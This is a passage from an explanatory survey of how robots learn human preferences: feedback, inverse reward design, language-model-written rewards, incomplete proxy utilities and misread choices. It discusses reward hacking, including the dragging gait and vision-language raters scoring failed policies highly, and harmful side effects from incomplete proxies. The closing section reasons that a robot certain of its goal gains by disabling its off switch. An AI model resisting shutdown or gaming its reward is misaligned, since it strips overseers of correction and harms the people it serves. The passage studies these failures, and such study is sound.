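If she takes the hall again the next day, it rises to 88%.

Since β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, no number of such choices can determine the overall size of the weights. This is harmless if the robot uses only the learned weights, but it matters when a designer adds a term by hand, such as −500 for a fall. How heavily a fall counts relative to a disturbance then depends on which β the designer assumed.

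### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

People also reveal their preferences by pushing a robot arm away or telling the robot to stop. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula can cover many such cases. The robot needs to know which options the person was choosing from and which robot behaviour each option stands for. It can then apply the noisily rational model to the utilities of those behaviours.

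| What the person does | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | That trajectory |
| Pushes the arm | Every possible push | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the robot understands | All trajectories that comply with it |
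| Switches the robot off, or doesn't | Off, or no action | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state it could be in | Past behaviour that leads to that state |
| Writes a reward function | Every function she could have written | What the robot would do with it in training |

The options a person rejected are part of the evidence about what she wants. A robot that never moved would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water," but someone who wanted it to stay still would presumably have said so. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path likewise suggests that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

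A robot can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces of evidence are independent given the weights. If the daughter steers the robot through the hall once and then picks the hall when comparing the same two routes, the probability of the balanced weights again reaches 88%.

The main risk is that the robot learns the wrong weights because it assumes the wrong set of options. It has to assume most of these sets, since only a comparison shows them to the person.

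### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is demanding because someone has to perform the whole task or guide the robot through it. But it rules out many weightings at once, because the person chose one trajectory over all the others. It provides little information about places the person had no reason to visit. Dragan gives the example of a map with two equally valuable spots. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so the robot has trouble inferring that the other is just as good. A teacher visits both to show the robot that they are equally valuable, although this is less efficient.

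A comparison takes much less effort but provides less information. If the person never makes mistakes, each answer rules out the weightings that favour the trajectory she rejected. A choice between two options can at best halve the number of weightings, so narrowing 1,000 down to one takes at least ten answers. An answer also gives no information about how much a feature matters if it has the same value in both trajectories, as when both reach the bedroom.

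Jeon and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot chose the kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The calculation can also include how much of the person's time each kind takes, which could well change the order for someone who finds it hard to guide a heavy robot arm.

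### Learning from a push

Many robot arms give way when someone pushes them and then return to their original path, so a person who thinks the arm is carrying her cup too high has to keep pushing it down. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the weights in the arm's utility function are wrong.

Formally, the problem is a POMDP in which the correct weights are a hidden part of the state and each push is an observation. Solving it exactly is too slow for a moving arm, so the robot keeps a single estimate of the weights, adjusts it after each push and replans the rest of the movement. In simulation, this shortcut performed almost as well as a fuller solution computed offline.

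Suppose a push raises the feature "close to the table" by 0.4 but also tilts the cup, which lowers the feature "upright" by 0.1. A robot that adjusts every weight in proportion to these changes will lower the cup, but it will also give less weight to keeping the cup upright. Losey and colleagues avoid this by adjusting only the weight of the feature that changed most.

Ten people tested the basic method by correcting an arm as it carried a cup. At first, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact than an arm that gave way and then returned to its path. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other arm. They did not find the learning arm more predictable.

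A second study with twelve people compared the two ways of adjusting weights. Adjusting one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. It clearly gave better final weights when both the height and the tilt needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it kept the cup's tilt closer to the ideal but learned the height less accurately.

In both studies, the researchers chose the correct movement and showed it to participants beforehand. The results are therefore good evidence that people can convey a preference by pushing, but they do not show that the robot would discover people's own preferences. Nearly all participants also had technical backgrounds.

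### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Adjusting one weight at a time reduces the ambiguity of a push but doesn't remove it. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the laptop instead. She edits a virtual scene while the robot repeats the same motion, and stops when she finds the motion acceptable. Since only the laptop has moved, its new position must be what made the motion acceptable.

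Their system, FERRET, uses these edits to learn a new feature, such as "over the laptop", rather than a weight. Each edit yields a series of states running from bad to acceptable, and a neural network learns to give them steadily falling values. The researchers compared three versions of the network with an earlier method.

In one test, the arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the robot learned from movements of the arm, every method treated the area around both objects as bad. When it learned from movements of the laptop, the version with hand-built measures of the arm's position relative to each object came close to the right answer, while the two versions that learned such relations marked too wide an area as bad. Those two did better when the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, and correctly learned that a closed cup made almost no difference.

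Ngui and colleagues produced all the edits themselves, so nobody yet knows whether other people would find this way of teaching natural. The method also requires a virtual copy of the scene and takes more effort than a push. An edit cannot convey preferences about the robot's own speed or posture, and the system doesn't yet learn how much the new feature should count against a longer path. The researchers suggest it could learn this from edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable.

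### Whether to ask or wait

Robots can learn from human feedback, which they either ask for or wait for people to offer. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies in which robots learned from real participants and the researchers also measured effects on those participants. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 people. Only one study measured trust and only one measured how safe people felt.

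In one experiment, 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. Participants could give a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group received a prompt after every third delivery, and the other chose when to respond.

| | Prompted | Chose when to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
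| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Responses from people who chose when to respond were a much better match than prompted responses for how safe participants later said they had felt. This seems plausible, because people can react as soon as a robot comes too close, whereas a prompt may arrive long afterwards. But the prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robots always stopped a metre from people, so participants could reasonably call the distance sufficient even if they disliked it.

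Coroiu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting yields more data without more effort is too strong. They found no credible difference in mental workload or in time per response, but the workload estimate is imprecise, and people who respond almost twice as often at the same speed spend almost twice as long responding.

Silence is also hard to interpret when a robot waits for feedback. The researchers excluded four more participants because they never gave feedback. Those participants may have been satisfied, busy with the crates or unsure how to respond. The experiment didn't use the feedback to train a robot, so it doesn't show which group's responses would have produced a better one.

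### The designer's reward as a clue

A reward function is also evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her function doesn't mention lava. If the robot optimizes the function as written, it gets no penalty for crossing lava and will drive through it to save time.

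*Inverse reward design* assumes that a designer is more likely to write a function if it produces good behaviour in the situations she had in mind:

P(written function | true w) ∝ exp(β × expected true utility of the resulting behaviour in training)

Suppose the true weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10, each equally likely. Alice's training map has no lava, so all three weights make her equally likely to have written the function she did, and the probabilities stay at one third each. The robot therefore treats the weight on lava as unknown, whereas a literal reading of her function would set it to zero. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the functions the robot considers as possibly true need not be ones the designer could have written.

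A robot that knows the weight is uncertain may still cross the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one patch saves 2 units. Its utility is −8, +2 or +12, depending on the weight, which averages +2, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The worst case for the shortcut is −8, so the robot goes around.

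A weakness of this rule is that adding the same amount to every outcome in one candidate function can change the robot's choice, which wouldn't happen if the robot maximized expected utility. Suppose function A gives crossing a floor 10 and waiting 8, while function B gives crossing 1 and waiting 2. The worst cases are 1 for crossing and 2 for waiting, so the robot waits. Subtracting 8 from both of A's numbers still leaves crossing 2 points ahead in A, but the worst cases become 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, so the robot crosses. The designer therefore has to choose a common reference point for all the candidates. In the researchers' trials, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference point.

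In simulation, robots that treated the written function as a clue to what the designer wanted entered lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. The robots that treated it as a clue did worse when their software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target. The researchers used simulated designers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the formula correctly describes how real designers make mistakes.

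The method adds very little work for a designer, because she would have written the function anyway and only has to record what she had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces her work further by letting her write a separate function for each environment and then combining the functions as evidence. But neither method can determine the weight of something that none of those environments contained. A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to solving this.

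### Language models that write the reward

Designers can now have a language model write the reward function. Systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward give the model a description of the task and the robot's surroundings, and the model returns the function as program code. The designer only has to write a sentence or two, which leaves much for the model to fill in. If the designer asks for a four-legged robot to trot forward, the code may mostly reward forward motion. The robot can then score well by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs.

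Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, add a step in which another model watches the result. Their system repeats the following cycle:

1. A language model writes a reward program.
2. A simulator trains a new policy with it from scratch.
3. A model that can interpret video watches the robot from several angles and describes how its behaviour differs from the request.
4. The system stores the program, the policy and these observations in a tree, in which each branch is a revision of an earlier program.
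5. Language models in three roles (one proposes, one criticizes and one decides) choose which program to revise and how.

At the end, the system returns the policy whose recorded behaviour best matches the request.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other systems on seven simulated tasks, including a trot, a canter and a sideways crab-crawl. Three other vision-language models, which take images and text, rated how well the movements matched the requests. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the best rival 3.56. People who compared videos of three gaits preferred ROOT's in 51–63% of cases, so the advantage was small for at least one gait. A policy trained in simulation also made a real four-legged robot trot.

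On the three tasks where the researchers removed the system's access to the record of earlier attempts, average accuracy fell from 51% to 11%. It fell to 2% when they also removed the video feedback.

This cycle of training, watching and adjusting is the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues criticized, except that models now carry it out. Sadikoglu and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of practitioners tuned rewards by hand and 89% reported rewards that were less than ideal. Automating the process should save much of that labour. Overfitting also matters less in one respect, because ROOT delivers the trained policy and nobody has to reuse the reward program elsewhere. But all seven tasks concern how a robot moves by itself, so they provide no evidence that a language model can judge how much a resident minds being startled.

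### Scores from vision-language models

A vision-language model can also supply the reward itself. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. In VLM-RMs, the reward is how closely a camera image matches a description of the task. RL-VLM-F trains a separate reward function on comparisons between images, which the model makes instead of a person. VLM-CaR has the model write scoring code so that the system needs to query it less often. ReWiND uses demonstrations to learn a reward that depends on the instruction, then uses that reward to adapt a policy to new tasks without further demonstrations.

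All these methods save people time, but the robot learns from a model's judgments, which may differ from what people prefer. The error can be large. In the ROOT study, vision-language models gave one rival system's trotting policy 3.94 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was 0%. The same system scored 4.17 for another gait, with an accuracy of about 7%. A policy trained to maximize such ratings could learn incorrect movements that look right to the models.

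Developers can use the same kinds of scores to train *vision-language-action policies*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a policy usually begins by imitating recorded demonstrations, which requires no utility function. It then attempts tasks, a scoring model rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated movements more likely. One common technique also penalizes the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't lose what it learned from the demonstrations. The best policy under this penalty satisfies:

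new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / τ)

τ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the behavior it learned from demonstrations. Suppose the policy has learned to pass close to the resident's chair 80% of the time and to go around by the hall 20% of the time. The scores are 1 for the chair and 3 for the hall, and τ is 1. After training with these scores, the policy takes the hall about 65% of the time and passes the chair about 35%. A planner that used the same scores would always take the hall.

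### Does the trained robot still consult a utility?

Losey and colleagues' arm uses its utility function whenever it replans, so a push that changes a weight changes the rest of the movement. ROOT needs its reward program only during training. The trained policy turns sensor readings directly into movements without calculating how good they are. The same is true of a vision-language-action policy trained on scores, unless the designer keeps the scoring model to choose among movements the policy proposes.

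A policy trained this way is shaped by a utility function but doesn't evaluate one when it acts. Its behaviour also reflects the demonstrations it started from and any errors that training didn't correct. A designer can calculate how much risk is worth taking under the training reward, but has to test the policy to find out how much risk it actually takes.

A trained policy is also harder to change than a planner. If the resident wants more space around her chair, the designer of a planning robot can increase one weight. A trained policy needs either further training or an instruction such as "keep away from the chair", which will work only if the policy has learned to connect those words with the right behaviour.

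## What happens when the robot cannot represent what people care about, or why they act?

A robot that learns from people usually adjusts only the weights of features that a designer chose. If something people care about isn't among those features, its weight is in effect zero, and more demonstrations won't change that. A robot with the right features may still learn the wrong weights if it misunderstands why someone acted.

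### A concern the designer left out

Suppose a household robot divides nine units of effort a day among three goods: clean rooms, cooked meals and clear walkways. Each good is worth the square root of the effort it gets, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. An even split gives each good 3 units, for a total true utility of 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20.

Now suppose the designer forgot the walkways, so the robot's proxy utility counts only rooms and meals. At the even split, the proxy is 2 × √3 = 3.46. The robot maximizes it by moving all the walkway effort to rooms and meals, which gives shares of 4.5, 4.5 and 0. The proxy is then 2 × √4.5 = 4.24, and the true utility is also 4.24 because the walkways add nothing. Compared with the even split, the proxy is 22% higher and the resident's utility is 18% lower.

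Knox and colleagues advised designers to check for missing attributes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what can happen when an attribute is missing. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps changing the world until it can raise its proxy no further.

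If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

This need not harm anyone. If each good were worth its share instead of the square root of its share, the total would be 9 however the robot divided its effort, so neglecting the walkways would not harm the resident. The harm in the example comes from diminishing returns, because the robot moves effort from a good where it matters a lot to goods that already have plenty.

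### How large the loss can be

The loss in the example is limited because the robot can't spend less than nothing on the walkways. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It states that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to any level you care to name, however low, if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is closed and bounded.)
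- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The guarantee fails without the first condition, because the robot can then keep improving at least one incomplete proxy while the person's utility repeatedly returns to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are again the main reason the first condition would hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility added by a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. Suppose that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the resources needed for each further unit of an attribute never approach zero. The condition then holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

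To see how bad this can get, suppose the robot can also make the walkways worse than it found them, by leaving buckets and boxes wherever it last used them. This saves effort, so it counts as a negative share. Square roots don't work for negative numbers, so let a share of s be worth 1 − e⁻ˢ instead:

| Share for the walkways | Share for each other good | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
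| 3 (even split) | 3 | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| −3 | 6 | 1.995 | −17.1 |
| −5 | 7 | 1.998 | −145 |

The robot fills the walkways with clutter for a gain of less than 0.1. Such harm is called a *negative side effect*, and it typically arises when designers leave out something that seemed irrelevant. If asked what they want from a cleaning robot, few people would think to mention boxes on the stairs.

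The theorem describes where optimization ends, but a real robot may stop long before that, and the early stages can raise true utility. If the robot starts with shares of 3, 1 and 5 in the square-root example, moving two units from the walkways to the meals raises true utility from 4.97 to 5.20. Further moves then reduce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they modelled a system that recommends content to users. The true utility depended on four attributes, but the proxy included only two of them. True utility rose at first, but ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included. A short trial can therefore make an incomplete utility function look sound, and a better planner can make the eventual result worse.

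### Limiting the damage

One remedy is for the robot to leave every attribute that the proxy omits exactly as it found it. If the proxy is otherwise correct, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. But the robot then has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this remedy by penalizing changes to the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 version compares the probable state of the world with what it would have been if the machine had never existed. But a penalty on all change also discourages useful changes, and somebody has to choose its weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such methods to remain hard to make robust.

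Another remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before she reacts, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which takes from unmentioned attributes only what it can use for the ones in the proxy. If she lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, small improvements in the proxy also improve her true utility. She must then update the list before the robot goes too far. The remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with her reactions and doesn't obstruct her.

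The two remedies work best together. At each step, she lists only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds everything else constant. Under the paper's assumptions, which include diminishing returns, repeating this leads to the best possible state. With starting shares of 3, 1 and 5, the square-root example gives:

| Method | Final shares | True utility |
|---|---|---|
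| No robot | 3, 1, 5 | 4.97 |
| Fixed proxy (rooms and meals) | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 |
| Fixed proxy, walkways held constant | 2, 2, 5 | 5.06 |
| Updated proxy, everything else held constant | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |

Updating the proxy seems the more practical remedy, since it is easier to notice that the walkways are filling up than to foresee it. But it works only if someone notices before a resident falls over the boxes.

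### A push that teaches the wrong lesson

When a robot learns from people, a missing feature can also distort what it learns about the features it does have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body while it carries a cup. The robot has a feature for the distance to the table but none for the distance to her. Her push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wanted this and carries the cup lower for the rest of the movement, which she then has to correct as well.

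When a robot cannot represent what a person cares about, its hypothesis space, the set of utility functions it can consider, doesn't contain the right one. A designer could add a missing feature, such as the distance to a person's body, but Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will eventually fail to capture the reason for some human action.

Keeping a probability for every hypothesis doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that she wants the cup lower and that she is happy with its height. Her push had a probability of only 0.2% under the first and 0.02% under the second. The robot's belief that she wants the cup lower still rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02) = 91%. Probabilities of 80% and 8% would give the same 91%, so the result doesn't show that neither hypothesis explains the push.

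The robot needs a way to conclude that none of its hypotheses is right. Suppose it adds a third hypothesis, that she pushed for a reason the other two don't cover, and gives her push a probability of 1% under it. If all three were equally likely before the push, the third now has a probability of 82%, and the hypothesis that she wants the cup lower has 16%.

### Measuring whether any hypothesis fits

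Bobu and colleagues get this effect from the rationality parameter β, which Fisac and colleagues had used to measure a robot's confidence in its predictions of where people will walk. In Bobu and colleagues' work, a low estimate of β means the robot can't explain the push.

Estimating β and all the weights together is too slow for a moving arm, so the robot first asks how efficient the push was. It calculates the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

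β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest one with the same effect, ‖u‖² is the squared strength of a push, and k is the number of directions in which a push can vary.

Suppose she can push in two directions, and she pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways. The squared strength is 9 + 16 = 25. Pushing 3 units straight down would have brought the arm just as close to the table, with a squared strength of 9. The difference is 16, so β = 2 / (2 × 16) ≈ 0.06, which means the table is a poor explanation for her push. If she had pushed 3 units down and only 0.5 sideways, the difference would have been 0.25, and β would have been 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4.

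To find out which values of β to trust, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm once to correct a particular feature, then varied which features the robot could represent. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot could represent the feature that the person was correcting. The robot can use these recordings to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it can represent. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights.

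The researchers tested the method with 12 participants, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot could represent the feature being corrected. In the other half it couldn't, so the best it could do was avoid learning something false. In those tasks, the cautious robot ended significantly closer to the desired movement than a robot that learned from every push. When the robots could represent the feature, the researchers found no significant difference. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted.

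That last result makes sense, because the method only stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion. The robot still doesn't know that she wants the arm further from her body. The study was also a fairly favourable test, because the researchers showed participants the desired movement beforehand and ten of the twelve had technical backgrounds.

### When the wrong explanation fits

The method fails if a known feature happens to explain what the person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Twelve people guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

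When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis, as it should have. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop would correct this error, if someone happened to give them.

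The robot also made the opposite mistake. Its formula included the distance to the table but added it up over the whole path, so the ideal movement dropped straight to the table and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt at keeping the cup low, though all 12 together led to the right answer.

Adding features makes the first mistake more likely, because a robot with more possible explanations can fit almost any single action to one of them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the robot would need much more human input to discover that no single explanation fits all of it.

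When a robot with low confidence is working with a person, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask. When it is assisting someone, they suggest that it ignore the correction and carry on. Asking seems better in both cases if the person may have been pushing the arm away from their body for safety.

### Options the person never had

Even with the right features, a robot can misread a choice if it is wrong about what alternatives the person had. In the previous section, a robot watched a daughter take the hall route twice and became 88% sure that she cared as much about disturbing her mother as about saving time. Suppose a laundry basket was blocking the way past the chair on both days. The hall was then her only route, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from her taking it, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

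*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts. She notices only the expensive packet, because its packaging is flashy. The robot assumes that she also considered a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts, so it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To find out which mistakes matter most, they simulated people who demonstrated paths through four grids containing lava. The simulated person chose the best path from one set, while the robot assumed that she was choosing from another. Regret here means how much worse the robot then performed than a robot that knew her real options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped. Each row averages 24 trials:

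| Robot's mistake about her options | Did she have the best option in either set? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't hurt performance. But in the last row, one trial reached a regret of 24.7.

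The first two rows cancel out because, if she would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both versions are equally likely. This result describes the average, and single trials in those rows varied a good deal. It also does not apply to a robot that always makes the mistake in the same direction.

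The worst errors occur when a person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one simulated case, a person had to choose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that her other options were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she preferred long paths with as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since the robot's set is then more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This is reasonable advice, but it wouldn't help in the peanut example. The shopper noticed only one packet, so adding the better one to the robot's set misleads it. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot thought she had also rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That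 extra path caused a regret of 0.666.

All these people were simulated, and most of the sets were random, so we can use the numbers to compare how bad different kinds of mistake are, but not to estimate how often a robot in a kitchen would make them.

### Acting and teaching

A robot can also misread someone who is trying to teach it. A robot that interprets her actions *literally* assumes she is just doing the task as well as she can. That assumption is wrong for the teacher in Dragan's example, who visits both of two equally valuable spots on a map although one would be enough.

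Suppose going to the near spot takes 1 minute and visiting both takes 4. The robot is estimating how much she minds each minute, and starts with penalties of 1 and 0.1 per minute as equally likely. With β = 1, someone who was just doing the task would visit both spots about 5% of the time if the penalty were 1 and 43% of the time if it were 0.1. When she visits both, a literal robot becomes 90% sure that she hardly minds spending time, but she spent the extra three minutes for the robot's benefit.

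A robot that always expects to be taught makes a different mistake by treating ordinary actions as lessons. Suppose it thinks a teacher would visit both spots 90% of the time if both were valuable, and 5% of the time if the far one were worthless. A person in a hurry goes only to the near one. The robot's belief that the far spot is valuable falls from 50% to about 10%, although someone just doing the task would have skipped it whether or not it was valuable.

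Freedman and colleagues distinguish a wrong assumption about how much a person is teaching from a wrong set of options. A robot could avoid some of these mistakes by finding out whether the person is teaching it, for instance by asking for a lesson.

### A false picture of the robot

Someone who writes a reward function may know exactly what she wants but be wrong about what the robot will do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor has confused the two, so she rewards the robot for pressing the wrong switch, and it ends up in the unsafe state.

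They represent what she wants as expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states, such as never visiting the unsafe state and visiting the safe one at least some of the time. A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every plan she thinks the robot might choose would meet these expectations in the world as she understands it. It is *misspecified* if at least one of the robot's best plans breaks an expectation in the real world. Her reward function for the switches is both human-sufficient and misspecified.

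Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. In the switch example, any function she would accept favours the wrong switch. They conclude that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single true reward function behind the one she wrote.

That conclusion seems too broad. In the example, the robot can't act once it reaches an end state, and the reward functions score only actions, so the supervisor can only reward it for pressing a switch. If she could reward it for reaching the safe state, the same function would work in her picture of the world and in the real one. The theorem shows that a single true function may not exist, but the example gives no reason to think this is common when rewards depend on outcomes.

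Even when a person writes a reward function that rewards outcomes, her false beliefs about the robot can still cause trouble. If she thinks that it can't climb onto the table, she won't specify that it shouldn't. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot work out which expectations could have led her to write the function, ask about them, and then look for a plan that meets them in the real world, or recognize that none exists. They tested an algorithm of this kind on standard benchmark problems.

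### Asking about neglected features

Demonstrations have a similar ambiguity. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and vary her distance from the laptop. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) propose that the robot identify features whose importance is unclear and ask the person about them.

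One method assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant when they are paying attention to it. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't matter. It then names the feature most likely to have been neglected and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from both sets, it treats the first as weak evidence about the named feature and the second as weak evidence about the other features.

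In simulation, a robot arm learned from 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. With one neglected feature, the method recovered a better reward than asking about random features did. The gain was smallest for the cup's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features often kept the cup low too. With two neglected features, the method was still better, but the gain depended on the pair. It also worked with four irrelevant features, after a language model had removed those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary.

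Twelve people then taught a real arm. The robot asked for demonstrations in one of three ways, and the researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the reward it learned:

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Asked without guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current plan | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

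These differences are statistically significant, but the comparison is less clear because only the robot that named the feature gave the new demonstrations their special weighting. When Merker and colleagues used that weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017.

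Participants who were told to focus on one feature paid less attention to the rest. When they were showing the robot how to keep away from people, for example, their distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance. This is some evidence that taking demonstrations literally can mislead a robot, which would conclude from the variation that the laptop mattered less. Much of the benefit of asking people to focus on one feature may therefore come from the robot knowing how to interpret their demonstrations.

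People can still misunderstand the question. When the robot said that it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to show a safe working distance. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the effort that participants reported. Five participants liked this approach best, five preferred to see the robot's plan, and two preferred no guidance.

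The study also made the method's task easier, since the robot always named the right feature and participants knew all four aims in advance. In a home, the robot could miss a neglected feature that happened not to vary. If every demonstration took place in an empty kitchen, for example, the teacher might seem to have carefully controlled the distance to people. A language model that keeps only the features a typical person needs might also remove the one that matters to a resident with a painful wrist. And the robot can ask only about features already on its list, so it would never have asked about the walkways.

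### Mild and severe errors

How serious these errors are depends largely on what happens as the robot gathers more evidence. Neglecting a feature is a mild problem if the feature is on the robot's list, because a few demonstrations can show how much it matters. An unexplained push is also a mild problem if the robot recognizes it as unexplained, because the robot loses only a chance to learn.

When a robot makes a false assumption about why people act, more evidence can make its conclusions worse. If the laundry basket stays in place and the daughter takes the hall ten times, the robot's odds that she cares about disturbance as much as time rise to about 22,000 to 1. This happens because the basket affects every trip the same way, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over ten trips. The error is most severe when the robot learns the opposite of what she wants, as with the peanuts.

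When a robot's utility function omits something people care about, the harm depends on how much the robot can degrade it and how hard the robot optimizes. The resident lost 18% of her utility when the robot neglected the walkways and far more when it cluttered them, and the theorem sets no limit on the loss. A robot that relies on its own score cannot detect the harm, because the score keeps rising.

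## When should the robot yield to a person who objects?

A resident who finds that the robot has left boxes on the stairs can tell it to stop. Whether the robot should obey depends on how much it can learn from her objection about what she wants. It may also depend on whether she has the right to decide, even if she is wrong.

### Why a certain robot gains nothing from an objection

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of newspapers. Throwing them away is worth +2 to the resident if she has finished with them and −2 if she hasn't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. A robot that is certain she has finished expects +2 from going ahead. If it asks first, and there is a chance e that she stops it by mistake, it expects 2 − 2e, so asking is worse unless e is 0. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch, because being switched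 off would prevent the +2.

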